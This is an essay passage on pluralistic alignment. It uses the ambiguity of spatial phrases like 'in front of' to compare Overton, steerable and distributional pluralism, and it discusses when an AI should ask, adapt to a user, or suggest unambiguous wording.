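*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* describes steerable pluralism as a third alternative to a single reading, alongside Overton and distributional pluralism. A steerable model adopts the perspective that someone specifies.

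In the cup example, a model following Overton pluralism would return a picture for each reading or list the readings in a question. Steerable pluralism could be a setting that makes "in front of" mean the far side. This form is the most useful for a robot, which can carry out only one reading at a time, but the model must be able to apply every convention reliably. GPT-4o's difficulties with the car's viewpoint show that developers can't assume a model has this ability.

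Distributional pluralism, in which a model adopts each reading as often as a community does, is a poor goal for carrying out requests. A robot that picks readings at random in those proportions misreads more requests than one that always follows the majority. Matching the proportions is useful for a researcher who wants to simulate how a population speaks, but an individual user wants the robot to follow their own reading.

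### Coordination or plurality

The two assumptions in *Snell* also show why a request for a cup differs from a question about what "landscaping" means. A person who asks for the cup in front of the ball usually has a place in mind, so the request has a correct answer. The model doesn't know that answer, but it can find out by asking one question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues exclude words that clearly have one correct sense in context, and many spatial requests would fall outside their argument for a similar reason.

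Most of the harms to deliberation therefore don't apply to spatial requests. Someone who asks about fairness may benefit from hearing several accounts of it before deciding what they think, but few people asking for a cup want to compare accounts of "in front of" first. Listing all three placements helps only because the user can then pick the one they already had in mind.

Agreeing on a convention is also valuable in itself. If Americans interpret "in front of the ball" as Beller and colleagues' participants did, two randomly chosen Americans will disagree about its meaning about 38% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). If they all adopted the same convention, they would never disagree, and it wouldn't matter which one they chose. The choice does matter for "fair", because a society that agreed on a bad account of fairness would be worse off than one that kept arguing.

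That doesn't justify letting a model choose the convention for everyone. People whose reading is rarer in the training data would have to change their speech, and they would gain least from a convention that other communities already use. Spanish appears to have influenced some Indigenous languages in this way. A model with one reading for every language could have a similar effect on many languages at once, though nobody appears to have looked for it.

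Sailors use a separate word, "port", for the ship's own left, whichever way the speaker is facing, instead of agreeing on one reading of "left". Models could similarly avoid ambiguity with phrases such as "between you and the ball", which let people with different conventions understand each other without giving up their own.

Adapting to each user can also make it harder for users to coordinate with each other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that if a model interprets "equality" differently for different people, they may think they agree when they don't. For example, a German and a student from Shanghai might share a flat and a robot. The robot learns that the German uses "in front of" for the near side and the student uses it for the far side, so it always interprets their requests correctly. When the German leaves a note that the spare key is "in front of the vase", the student looks on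 the far side. If the robot had sometimes made mistakes, or had described what it was doing, they might have discovered the difference earlier. A model that drafts the note should write "between the vase and the door", because it can't adapt one sentence to two readers.

Some spatial words raise the concerns that Gur-Arieh and colleagues have about contested terms. Suppose a town bans parking "in front of the school", and a driver asks a model whether the ban covers the opposite side of the road. Parents, residents and shopkeepers may each prefer a different reading, and the councillors who voted for the ban may not have agreed on one. Asking the driver what they meant wouldn't help, since the driver didn't write the rule. The model should explain that the wording is ambiguous and suggest asking the council, because a confident "no" could leave the driver with a fine.
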